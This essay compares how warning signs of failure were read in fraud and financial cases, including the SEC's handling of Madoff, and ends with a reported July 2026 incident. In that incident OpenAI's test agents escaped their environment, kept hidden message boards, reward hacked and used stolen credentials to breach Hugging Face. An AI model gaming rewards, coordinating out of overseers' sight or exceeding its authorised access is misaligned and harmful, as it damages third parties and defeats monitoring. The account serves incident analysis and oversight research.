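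In earlier work, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied who exposed reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They left out lawsuits that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. In the 2007 draft, employees made 19% of the discoveries, industry regulators 16%, auditors and the media 14% each, and the SEC 6%. People whose job was to look for fraud found only 35% of the cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on company accounts, and slightly more than half afterwards.

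These figures show that employees are worth listening to, but not how often they are right, because the study started from known frauds and left out employees who complained about companies that had done nothing wrong. One result on false alarms is that rewards for exposing fraud against the government affected how much of it people detected without increasing the number of frivolous suits.

Counting complaints can mislead. *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch's study of the internal systems that let staff at more than 900 public companies report problems to management anonymously. An increase of one standard deviation in the use of these systems, roughly the gap between an average company and one with heavier use than five in six, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits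 over the next three years and 20.4% lower total settlements. Fines were also fewer and lower, according to Constantine Cannon's *Interview with George Washington University Professor Kyle Welch* (2019).

Stubben and Welch's explanation is that every company has problems and that reports help managers fix them early. Well-run companies might also encourage reports and attract fewer lawsuits, in which case the reports themselves might prevent little. A lack of reports is not reassuring under either explanation. Companies whose accounts suggested that managers were manipulating earnings used the reporting systems less. At Theranos, Balwani's order to Erika Cheung to process samples without question was more worrying than her complaint.

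### Signs that are too common

Accounting researchers have tried to detect manipulation from published accounts alone. Messod Beneish published a score in 1999 that combines measures such as how fast customers' unpaid bills are growing compared with sales. Patricia Dechow and colleagues published another in 2011, scaled so that 1 means average risk. Each score has a threshold above which a company looks suspicious.

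Dyck and colleagues found that among large companies that Andersen did not audit, 62% exceeded Beneish's threshold in 1998–2000 and 41% exceeded Dechow's. The SEC took action over the accounts of fewer than 5% of them in those years.

Those shares limit how useful the scores can be, whatever their hit rates. A sign can multiply the chance of failure by at most 1 divided by the share of all companies that show it, as with the health start-ups that lacked highly cited papers. The table also includes two signs from the Theranos case.

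| Sign | Group | Share with the sign | Most it can multiply the chance of failure by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneish score above threshold | Large listed US companies | 62% | 1.6 |
| No highly cited medical papers | Health start-ups valued above $1 billion | 47% | 2.1 |
| Dechow score above threshold | Large listed US companies | 41% | 2.4 |
| Serious deficiencies in haematology | Inspected laboratories | 0.6% | About 180 |

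Even if every company that faced SEC action had exceeded Beneish's threshold, a company above it would have had only about a 7% chance of facing such action. For Dechow's score, the chance would have been at most 11%. Some of the flagged companies that faced no action may still have misstated their accounts, since Dyck and colleagues estimate that 41% of large companies do so in an average year, even after leaving out clerical errors. But a regulator cannot use a score that flags half the market to choose the few companies to visit first.

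The upper limit is 180, and the real value is probably far lower. If only one unsafe laboratory in ten had such deficiencies, they would still multiply the chance by 18. But they are strong predictors partly because they appear late, since a laboratory that inspectors find is endangering patients has in one sense already failed.

### Credit booms

Financial crises are easier to study than fraud, because few of them stay hidden. In *Predictable Financial Crises*, Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) studied what happened after credit and asset prices had both grown rapidly for three years. Their data cover 42 countries from 1950 to 2016, according to Advisor Perspectives (2022). They placed a country in the "red zone" for businesses if credit growth was in the top fifth of the whole sample and stock market returns were in the top third. For households, they used household debt and house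 prices.

A country in the red zone had a 40% chance of entering a financial crisis within three years, compared with about 7% in normal times. This is strong evidence against the idea that crises are unpredictable. But six in ten red-zone alarms were not followed by a crisis within three years, so a government that cut off lending each time would often have done so unnecessarily. Milder measures, such as making banks hold more capital, would do less harm when the alarm is false.

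The researchers also drew the red zone's boundaries using data from the whole period, including the crises they were trying to explain. A regulator in 2004 would have had to draw them from earlier data. The measure also applies to a whole economy, so it could have signaled trouble in American housing without showing whether Washington Mutual or Wells Fargo was in more danger.

### Tether, which survived

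Tether promised to hold enough dollars to back every token of its dollar-linked cryptocurrency, much as FTX promised to keep its customers' assets available.

For years Tether broke its promise to back its tokens fully. The CFTC (2021) found that it had enough money in its accounts to do so on only 27.6% of the days in a 26-month sample from 2016 to 2018. Tether had mixed its reserves with the money of Bitfinex, a cryptocurrency exchange under the same control, and had sent some to Bitfinex during a "liquidity crisis". It had no written contract for at least 29 arrangements with third parties that held funds. Tether promised regular audits but never had one. It hired an accounting firm to review its reserves on a date it chose in advance, and Bitfinex moved more than $382 million into Tether's accounts before that date.

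Tether paid a $41 million penalty and survived the 2022 market crash that ruined FTX. In August 2026 the accounting firm KPMG completed Tether's first full audit, giving a clean opinion on its 2025 accounts. According to *Tether Completes First Big Four Audit as KPMG Signs Off* (Pratt, 2026), the reserves behind about $180 billion of tokens exceeded what Tether owed by $6.8 billion, and KPMG inspected every gold bar.

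KPMG's audit greatly weakens the old suspicion that Tether's money is missing, but outsiders still cannot check much. Tether has published neither the accounts nor KPMG's opinion letter, according to The Defiant's *Tether Clears First Full Audit From KPMG Without Publishing the Statements*. The audit also covers only the company in El Salvador that issues the tokens. FTX's accounts were split between auditors too. Without the statements, outsiders cannot see Tether's dealings with its affiliates.

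Tether's surplus is also thin. At the end of 2025, a fall of about 4% in the value of its reserves, which include gold and bitcoin, would have wiped out the surplus. Daodu (2026) reported in *Tether Made $1.5 Billion in Q3 and Doubled Its Reserve Cushion* that the surplus halved in the second quarter of 2026, from $8.23 billion to $4.11 billion, then recovered to $7.95 billion in the third.

The warning signs at Tether have so far been a false alarm about collapse, but they were right about dishonesty, since its reserves had fallen short and its statements about them had been misleading. A company in that position can survive if it earns enough to fill the gap before too many customers ask for their money. Tether keeps the income from its reserves, while Alameda had put much of its borrowed money into investments it could not sell quickly. One survivor is not enough to estimate a false-alarm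 rate, and Tether is a well-known example because it survived.

### Which signs predicted best

The list below ranks the signs by how much each should change an estimate of the chance of failure. Placing a checkable discrepancy above a credit boom is a judgement. Researchers have measured booms much better, but a serious discrepancy is probably rarer at sound companies, and it points to a particular company.

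| Rank | Sign | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A discrepancy between a company's claims and its records or test results | Serious haematology deficiencies appeared at 0.6% of inspected laboratories | Tether had one and survived |
| 2 | Rapid growth of both credit and asset prices | 40% chance of a crisis in three years, against 7% | Does not identify a company |
| 3 | A specific complaint from an employee with direct knowledge | Employees exposed 19% of known frauds | Nobody has counted the mistaken complaints |
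| 4 | A suspicious accounting score | At best multiplies the chance by 1.6 to 2.4 | Appears at about half of large companies |
| 5 | Secrecy, a charismatic founder, a weak board or fast growth | Several appeared at Theranos and FTX | Common at sound companies |

At Theranos and FTX, specific discrepancies were clearly better evidence than general features of the companies. A company with a famous founder and secret technology could still have had a working blood test, but Theranos's repeated failures of quality checks were very hard to explain away. The common ownership of FTX and Alameda was a reason to suspect that the exchange gave Alameda special treatment, but only the code could show whether it did.

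Secrecy and charisma are hard to score, so it is hard to measure how often they correctly predict failure. Market-wide data give some support for treating fast growth as a warning sign. In 2000–2001, around the peak of the technology boom, about 4.8% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light, compared with 2.3% in 2004–2005. Dyck and colleagues cite earlier research that found more companies start frauds in booms, when investors check less and cheating pays better.

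Subprime lending fits the pattern less well. Clayton's reviews were good evidence that investors were getting worse loans than they expected. But the size of the losses depended on the housing boom ending, so growth in credit and house prices was the better sign of a crash. Similarly, a discrepancy showed that Tether had made a false claim, but not whether the company would run out of money.

Specific evidence sometimes existed years before outsiders had access to it. FTX's engineers wrote Alameda's exemption more than three years before the collapse, and Theranos staff saw the Edison's checks fail two years before the federal inspection. Regulators can use the common signs to decide where to seek access to such evidence.

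Suppose a regulator inspects the 1,140 companies that showed the single sign in the first example, and finds a serious discrepancy at 90% of those that will fail and 2% of those that will not. That leaves 144 failing companies and about 20 sound ones, so a company with both the sign and the discrepancy has an 88% chance of failing. The regulator has inspected about a ninth of the market and found 72% of the future failures. A sign too weak to justify closing a company can therefore still justify inspecting it.

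### The missing numbers for AI

None of the three numbers is known for frontier AI companies. No leading developer has collapsed, so there are no failures from which to calculate a hit rate. A false-alarm rate cannot be calculated either, because it requires companies known to be sound, and a company that has not failed yet may still fail.

The base rate of collapse could lie anywhere in a wide range. Suppose five developers have each operated for four years without collapsing. If the true risk were 14% a year for each company, there would still be about a one in 20 chance of seeing no collapses. If it were 0.1%, a clean record would be almost certain. A sign as strong as the one in the first example would raise a 14% risk to 57%, but a 0.1% risk to only 0.8%. Two people who agree on the strength of the sign could therefore still disagree about whether to act, and the record would not be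 enough to settle the disagreement.

Even those 20 company-years overstate the evidence, because the developers use similar methods and share many chip suppliers and investors, so trouble at one could easily reach the others. Evidence about serious harm is weaker still, since developers replace their models every few months and a safe record with one model is a poor guide to a more capable successor. The credit-boom research would not fill the gap even if AI investment turned out to be a bubble, because it predicts crises in whole economies, not whether a model will hurt anyone.

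Researchers could measure some smaller things, such as how often an alert about a model's behaviour reveals a real problem. Companies would have to record false alarms as well as alerts that revealed real problems, and let outsiders see both counts. A company that reported more alerts would not necessarily be more dangerous, because it might be looking harder for problems.

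## Why regulators discounted the warnings

An inspection helps only if the inspectors check what the company tells them. Between 1992 and 2008 the SEC received six detailed complaints related to Bernard Madoff, a prominent New York broker who also managed money for investors. It carried out three examinations and two investigations without discovering that his investment business was a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays existing investors with money from new ones. Madoff confessed in December 2008. The ABA Journal puts the fraud at $65 billion, most of it profit he had invented.

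The SEC left an unusually full record of how it handled a correct warning. Its inspector general, David Kotz, reconstructed what went wrong from 3.7 million emails and interviews with 122 people, and summarised his findings for senators in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009).

### What the SEC checked

Madoff said he bought shares in large American companies and limited his losses with options, contracts that fix a price for a later trade. He reported steady gains year after year, regardless of the market. Harry Markopolos, an investment analyst in Boston, concluded that the returns were impossible and Madoff could not have traded as many options as he claimed. He sent the SEC versions of his analysis in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The 2005 version, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 red flags and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".

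Staff did not confirm Madoff's trades with an independent party in any inquiry. In two of the inquiries, staff looked mainly for front-running, in which a broker trades just ahead of a customer's large order to profit from the price change it will cause. The NASD, listed in the table, was the brokerage industry's own regulator and collected daily trading data.

| Inquiry | Prompted by | What staff looked for | Outside check |
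|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 examination and investigation | An associate of Madoff's offering "100%" safe investments | Fraud by the associate | Staff got the share depository's records from Madoff, not from the depository |
| 2004 examination, Washington | A hedge fund manager's complaint | Front-running | Staff drafted a letter to the NASD and never sent it |
| 2005 examination, New York | Sceptical emails found at another investment firm | Front-running and unfair sharing of trades between accounts | Barclays reported no recent trades in Madoff's account, and nobody followed up |
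| 2006 investigation, New York | Markopolos's 2005 complaint | Mostly whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser | The NASD reported no options positions on the date staff asked about, and they took no further steps |

Some SEC examiners had not read the complaints that prompted their 2004 and 2005 examinations of Bernard Madoff's firm. Outside consultants retraced those examinations for the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009). They found that members of the Washington team had not seen the hedge fund manager's complaint behind their examination, or all of its supporting documents. One New York examiner thought he might have read "snippets" of the emails that prompted his. Supervisors moved the Washington team to another project, and it never finished the examination.

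The New York examiners caught Madoff changing his story about how many advisory clients he had, from none to four to "closer to 15". An examiner wondered who could be on the other side of his options trades, but the team dropped the question when Madoff said he had stopped using options. The two teams examining him did not know about each other until Madoff told one that he had already given the other the same information.

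Markopolos's complaint impressed the SEC's Boston office. Managers there sent it to New York, where Madoff worked, because the agency was worried about offices hoarding cases. The head of the Boston office emailed his New York counterpart to stress its importance. According to Kotz in the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the SEC's Failure to Identify the Bernard L. Madoff Ponzi Scheme* (2010), the New York investigators discounted Markopolos because he was not an insider and had mentioned a bounty. He could have claimed a bounty only if Madoff was front-running, which Markopolos had called unlikely.

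In 2006 Madoff gave investigators his account number at the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which keeps the central record of who holds American shares. He later told Kotz's office that he expected the investigators to call DTC the next Monday and thought it was "game over", but nobody called.

The consultants themselves compared Madoff's paperwork with DTC's records for 26 January 2005. The paperwork showed a single client fund holding 35,682,300 shares in 14 large companies. DTC's records showed his whole firm holding 90,200 shares in those companies, about one four-hundredth as many.

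Markopolos blamed a lack of expertise. *SEC incompetence and secrecy over Madoff enrages Congress* reports his argument that a team of lawyers sent to look at derivatives will not find a fraud. Lack of expertise may explain why staff misjudged his mathematics, but comparing two share counts takes no knowledge of derivatives. Staff had also worried that outside data would take too long to read, but Kotz pointed out that there would have been very little of it, because Madoff was not trading for his clients.

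The consultants designed their test knowing about the fraud, which makes the right check look more obvious. Some of Madoff's other claims would also have been harder to test, since foreign institutions could have held the Treasury bills he said he owned. But the unsent letter to the NASD shows that SEC staff had thought of asking outsiders at the time.

### Divided jurisdiction

When several agencies share a field, each can leave a problem to another. This explains much about Theranos, where the FDA left the Edison to the laboratory regulator and New York officials received a complaint about a laboratory in California. It also explains much about FTX, whose main exchange was outside the reach of American inspectors. It explains less about subprime lending, where the Federal Reserve and the OTS had powers they barely used.

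The SEC could examine Madoff without another agency's permission, but its own offices failed to share what they knew, a problem that merging agencies would not have solved. The Washington team had not entered its examination in the SEC's tracking database, and the New York team did not check the database.

### Capture, and an attempt to measure it

Regulatory capture means that an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. It can result from bribes, officials' hopes of industry jobs, dependence on industry fees or sympathy. Capture is hard to measure, because an agency that gives high ratings may oversee better companies, and companies may seek out lenient agencies.

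Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues avoided both problems in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2013). A 1994 law requires many state-chartered American banks to alternate between state and federal examiners, usually every 12 or 18 months. Because the turns follow a set schedule, both kinds of examiner see the same banks in the same condition on average. Any consistent difference in their ratings must therefore come from the examiners.

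Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners also raised ratings more often, which undid some of the federal downgrades. The gap was widest in ratings of management quality, where examiners probably have the most discretion. Banks reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal examiners, and some began tidying their accounts shortly before a federal visit.

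States whose examiners were more lenient than their federal counterparts had more bank failures, and a wide gap between a bank's state and federal ratings predicted that it would get into serious trouble.

A 2012 draft of the study attributed part of the difference to capture by the industry. The 2013 version puts more weight on state officials' concern for the local economy, since they were most lenient where unemployment was high, and on their shortage of money and skilled staff. It found no support for the idea that officials were lenient in order to get jobs at banks. Whether sparing a bank to protect local jobs counts as capture depends on the definition, because voters may want officials to do it.

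State regulators objected to the study by Agarwal and colleagues, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* A weak local economy could make examiners lenient and also make banks fail, so the leniency may not have caused the failures. The sample included only banks with less than $10 billion in assets. The study cites Washington Mutual as an example of inconsistent oversight, but that bank was about 30 times the size limit and had a federal regulator.

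The argument that Washington Mutual captured the OTS rests on the fees it paid the agency. Nothing similar is known about Theranos, one of many thousands of laboratories that CMS oversaw. FTX courted the CFTC but never won the approval it wanted.

Kotz expected to find corruption at the SEC but did not. Although a former SEC official had married Madoff's niece, Kotz found no evidence that the relationship influenced the examinations. Madoff's reputation probably had more influence. He sat with junior examiners for hours, dropped names and told them he was on the shortlist to be the next SEC chairman.

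### Trust in other gatekeepers

People often skip a check because they think someone else has made it. Investors who had doubts about Madoff took comfort from the SEC's examinations, which he made a point of mentioning. One hedge fund professional who had read Markopolos's complaint told Kotz he was sure Madoff was not running a Ponzi scheme, because the SEC would have caught it.

Many private firms examined Madoff's business and decided not to invest. Kotz found that people were nervous about coming forward, and some who spoke to him called back to make sure their names were not in his report. The SEC therefore heard from only a few of the people who had doubts. Meanwhile, investors took its failure to act as a sign that there was nothing to find.

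Misplaced trust in gatekeepers is a strong explanation for why regulators discounted warnings about subprime lending, because they relied on credit ratings when deciding how much capital banks needed. At Theranos and FTX, the misplaced trust was mainly that of investors, who relied on drug companies' logos and audited accounts. That helps explain why investors kept supplying money, but does little to explain why agencies did not act. In the Madoff case, the SEC did not place much faith in his auditor. Two complaints questioned the auditor's independence, but the examiners did not look into it.

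### When small anomalies come to seem normal

In January 1986, hot gas escaped past the rubber seals in one of the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets, and the shuttle broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights and, each time the shuttle returned safely, became more willing to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, people mostly followed the rules while their idea of what was normal shifted.

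Barry Turner, a British sociologist, had described a similar process in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), drawing on official inquiries into accidents such as the 1966 collapse of a coal-waste tip onto a school in Aberfan, Wales. He argued that disasters have an incubation period, in which events that contradict an organisation's beliefs pile up without anyone recognising what they mean. Two of the patterns he found also appear in the Madoff case. Organisations dismissed complaints from outsiders, as the New York investigators dismissed Markopolos's, and a familiar problem distracted them from the real one, as front-running distracted the SEC.

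The OTS's treatment of Washington Mutual closely matches Vaughan's description because each year without large losses made the examiners' criticism seem less urgent. At Theranos, failed quality checks became routine in the laboratory, but CMS did not see them until late 2015. FTX is a poor match because Bankman-Fried arranged Alameda's exemption deliberately.

This explanation only partly fits the SEC. Examiners accepted Madoff's contradictions one at a time, but nobody had put them together, so examiners could not get used to the pattern. Vaughan and Turner also both worked backwards from disasters, so their work cannot show how often organisations tolerate minor faults without harm.

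### Shared assumptions at the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has no power over banks, but it is supposed to warn its member countries about economic risks. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, lists groupthink among the reasons the IMF gave so little warning of the financial crisis. Most of the staff were economists who thought a major crisis in a rich country was unlikely, and they hesitated to challenge central banks that had more data and many highly qualified economists of their own.

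Iceland's banks grew from about 100% of the country's annual output in 2003 to almost 1,000%. A member of the IMF's board said the country was in effect operating like a hedge fund. The IMF's 2007 report on Iceland noted the size of the banks but called the country's medium-term prospects "enviable". In 2009 IMF staff applied a new risk model to data available in 2006, and it rated Iceland, the United States and the United Kingdom at high risk of a crisis in 2007. The evaluators acknowledged that the model's designers had the benefit of hindsight.

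IMF staff accepted most of the recommendations but disputed the diagnosis. In their response (2011), they called groupthink "as much a description as an explanation". They pointed out that most financial experts outside the IMF had also missed the crisis, and that the few the evaluators praised for seeing it coming were economists trained much like the IMF's own. They also said that they had lacked data on banks' hidden exposures and that national supervisors had resisted sharing it. The response is persuasive about the missing data on American banks, but much less so about Iceland, where the most alarming figure was in the IMF's own report.

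Shared assumptions are a good explanation for why regulators did not foresee the fall in American house prices, which lenders and analysts also missed. They do not explain Theranos, because the New York official who read Tyler Shultz's description recognised the practice as cheating. Regulators would have missed FTX's shortfall even without a mistaken assumption, because they could not see the ledger. Shared assumptions did matter at the SEC, where hardly anyone could believe that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme.

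### The price of a false alarm

Officials may also ignore a warning because acting on it is risky for them. Several senior IMF staff told the evaluators that expressing strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career". They saw no penalty for colleagues whose conventional judgements proved wrong.

Suppose *p* is the chance that a warning is true, *F* is the harm from acting on a false one and *M* is the harm from ignoring a true one. Acting is worthwhile when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means *p* must be above *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). If a missed fraud harms the public 50 times as much as a needless inspection, a regulator should inspect whenever the chance of fraud is above about 2%. But an official who would suffer four times as much from a false alarm as from a miss would wait until the chance was above 80%. If a warning sign raised the chance of fraud to 14%, that official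 would not order an inspection even though one was justified.

SEC examiners had reasons to hold back too. Managers cared about how many examinations staff completed, and when one team wanted to stay longer at Madoff's firm, a supervisor said it was time to move on. The New York team thought they might face legal liability if they contacted the funds that invested with him. When junior staff pressed Madoff for documents, he responded aggressively, and their superiors gave them little support.

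This is evidence of pressure, but it does not show what happened to officials who raised false alarms. Neither Kotz nor the IMF's evaluators compared those officials' careers with the careers of officials who missed something. The explanation is also so flexible that it could account for almost any failure to act. It is plausible for the OTS, where an examiner who curbed Washington Mutual's profitable lending would certainly have faced complaints, while the losses from that lending were uncertain. It fits Theranos less well, because CMS inspectors acted on Erika Cheung's letter within days. At FTX, the risk officer who lost her job after raising an alarm worked for the company, not for a regulator.

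### The case for the regulators

Regulators receive far more warnings than they can investigate. The SEC was getting hundreds of thousands of tips, complaints and referrals a year, according to its inspector general's office. Reviewing 200,000 of them for an hour each would take 100 people a full year. Most of these warnings were probably much less specific than Markopolos's, but someone still had to work out which ones mattered.

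Even Markopolos's complaint about Madoff was less clear-cut than it now looks. According to Time's *Harry Markopolos really did have the goods on Bernie Madoff*, *The Wall Street Journal* thought parts of it were "little more than rumor or innuendo". The Time article found the case compelling but acknowledged that hindsight played a role. In an email to the SEC, *Resubmitted Madoff SEC Meeting.doc* (2005), Markopolos allowed a slight chance that the returns were real and came from front-running. The SEC therefore had reason to look for front-running, but it should not have limited its search almost entirely to that.

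IMF staff argued that if officials face pressure to warn more often, they may list every conceivable risk to protect themselves, and governments will stop listening.

This defence is strongest where the evidence was ambiguous and acting on it would have had serious downsides. A regulator who cut off subprime lending in 2005 would have denied many people loans based on a forecast of falling house prices that most experts rejected. The defence also applies to the CMS inspector who visited Theranos in 2012 and the FDIC officials who wrote to FTX US, since neither had strong evidence of fraud.

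The defence is much weaker once an agency has decided that a warning deserves attention. The SEC spent years looking into Madoff, and Kotz told senators that extra staff would not have helped if they had made the same mistakes. Asking DTC for his share holdings would have put almost no burden on an honest broker, so staff could have done it without believing Markopolos. At Washington Mutual, the warnings came from the OTS's own examiners.

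The consultants recommended requiring examiners to check a sample of trades or balances with an independent party whenever someone makes a specific allegation of fraud. Under such a rule, examiners would make the check even if they found the accusation hard to believe. The SEC's examination office accepted this recommendation and the other 36.

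## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models and datasets. People at OpenAI had advance warning, but there is no sign that any regulator did. In the Madoff case, by contrast, the SEC had received detailed complaints for years.

Most of the public evidence also comes from OpenAI, mainly from a technical report it published on 26 August and a shorter companion piece, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

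### From May to July

The models were running as agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer. OpenAI was measuring their hacking ability with ExploitGym, a test in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the models without some of the safeguards used in its public products, because those safeguards would have hidden what the models could do. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

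The first signs came from training runs in May. By 13 May, agents that were supposed to work separately were leaving notes for one another on an internal software service. That day, one of them used someone's exposed login credential to search Hugging Face. OpenAI does not mention anyone noticing at the time. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the service as a message board and found that agents had accessed the internet without permission.

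On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the message board and trying to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

Late on 4 July, heavy agent activity crashed the software service. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), and it resumed the hacking tests on 7 July.

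Between 8 and 13 July, hundreds of agents worked together to escape the test environment and break into Hugging Face, apparently to get credit for problems they had not properly solved. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the intrusion reached 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and exposed some internal data and four private code repositories. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its products or its customers' data, so it is evidence about the harm AI systems can do, not about the company's finances.

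Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. It had revoked the affected credentials and told law enforcement (Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026)). It had first tried to analyse the attack with leading companies' AI models, but their safety restrictions blocked the work, so it switched to another model, GLM (Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026)).

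On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later another alert led OpenAI to discover that agents had taken control of part of its own cloud systems. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already revoked them while responding to the attack, which is how OpenAI learned that it was responsible (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI publicly admitted its role on 21 July.

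In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the activity on its own network, but the company did not connect it to Hugging Face until a week after the intrusion there had ended.

### Who saw each sign

The last column counts the days to 11 July, when the agents first compromised Hugging Face's production systems.

| Date | Sign | Who saw it | What they decided | Reason | Lead time |
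|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Agents left each other notes, and one used an exposed Hugging Face credential | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has disclosed | None | Nobody was looking | 59 days |
| About 26 May | Agents used the message board and reached the internet | An internal team | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 46 days |
| 27 June | A security alert about the research network | Responders and on-call staff | Let the test continue | Not disclosed | 14 days |
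| 5 July | An outage, and evidence of administrator-level control | Incident responders | Repaired the service and restarted tests on 7 July | They believed they had fixed the problem | 6 days |

These lead times are far shorter than those in subprime lending, but stopping a test is much quicker than reforming a mortgage market. OpenAI stopped its ExploitGym runs on 19 July, shortly after it began investigating the alert, so two weeks would have been ample time to act.

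OpenAI has not explained the decision of 27 June. A hacking test should produce activity that looks like hacking, so the on-call staff may have thought the test was working as intended. If such tests often set off alerts, the alert by itself was a weak sign. But the responders had also learned that the agents were communicating, which the test did not allow. OpenAI's beliefs about its test did not match what was happening in it, and this kind of mismatch was the strongest sign at Theranos and FTX. Pausing one test would also have caused little disruption.

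OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage either did not know about the message board or did not understand its importance. The team that saw it in May could have told them, and OpenAI has not said why the team did not.

In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". In the companion piece it wrote "should have". OpenAI did not say in either that an earlier response would have prevented the break-in, although The Next Web ran the headline *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A response on 27 June could plausibly have prevented it, because ending the test would have stopped those agents. It is less certain that a response in May would have, because the agents were then in different training runs and OpenAI would have had to recognise a general problem from a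 few odd cases.

### What the training had rewarded

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the approaches that score well more likely. A model can score well by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that some agents had earned rewards after tampering with their environment or finding answers they were not supposed to see. This behaviour and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal-only model.

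OpenAI says the rewards may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in the July tests, but it has not shown how much they mattered. It also gave the agents an unusually long time to work on problems that may have had no solution, since ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved.

The records existed before July, but OpenAI searched them for these patterns only after the incident. It already had chain-of-thought monitors, software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags worrying content. It used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's coding work with AI, but not on these hacking tests. OpenAI's reason for removing other safeguards does not apply here, because a monitor that only reads the reasoning would not have lowered the scores.

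According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour, so this is little evidence that they would catch a different kind of failure.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, moved staff to security and safety work, and locked away the internal-only model. At the end of August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also delayed Astra, its next major model, which has since come out.

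OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. It says it is also isolating its test environments more strictly and writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

The most relevant change is that staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 27 June the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it, but the new rule makes pausing the default. That default reduces the personal risk of acting on a false alarm, which seems to have held back officials at the SEC and the IMF.

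The rule still depends on what counts as a false alarm. In June the responders correctly traced the alert to a hacking test. If staff treat an alert as false once they know which test caused it, they could make the same mistake again.

### What critics say the report left out

Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents. Readers therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI had told the agents to stay within the test environment. She also found OpenAI's report less technical than Hugging Face's, which included code and evidence from its systems.

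Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to require companies to publish records of what their engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he also asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power to build cyber defences. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reports that its experts think the postmortem leaves broader questions about standards and governance unanswered.

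OODA Loop's *What Happened* argues that OpenAI cannot blame the message board on the special conditions of a hacking test, because the board began while the models were in training. OpenAI's own dates support this, since the first notes appeared in May, before the late-June ExploitGym run that set off the first alert.

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, carried out an outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and examined events from 26 June to 13 July. The review did not cover the May observation, and it examined the agents' behaviour, not the staff's decisions. Outsiders have little besides OpenAI's word for what its staff knew and why they carried on.

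OpenAI also released its account in stages. Its statement of 21 July described the break-in but none of the earlier signs. A week later it added that the agents had used accounts at four other services. It first described the message board on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did so in a talk, after the organisers had approached it, rather than in a written report. Investigations often produce facts gradually, so the staged release does not prove concealment. But in September, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that agents had used an outside website as another message board and that OpenAI had kept quiet about it for weeks.

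### Was it an ordinary security failure?

Some commentators think talk of rogue AI obscures a familiar kind of mistake. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar calls the incident a systems problem more than a problem of alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. He objects to accounts that attribute human feelings to the agents and would prefer something closer to an air-crash report. The blog post *AI vendors can't be trusted to secure their systems* blames weak protections at OpenAI and a vulnerable production database at Hugging Face.

 

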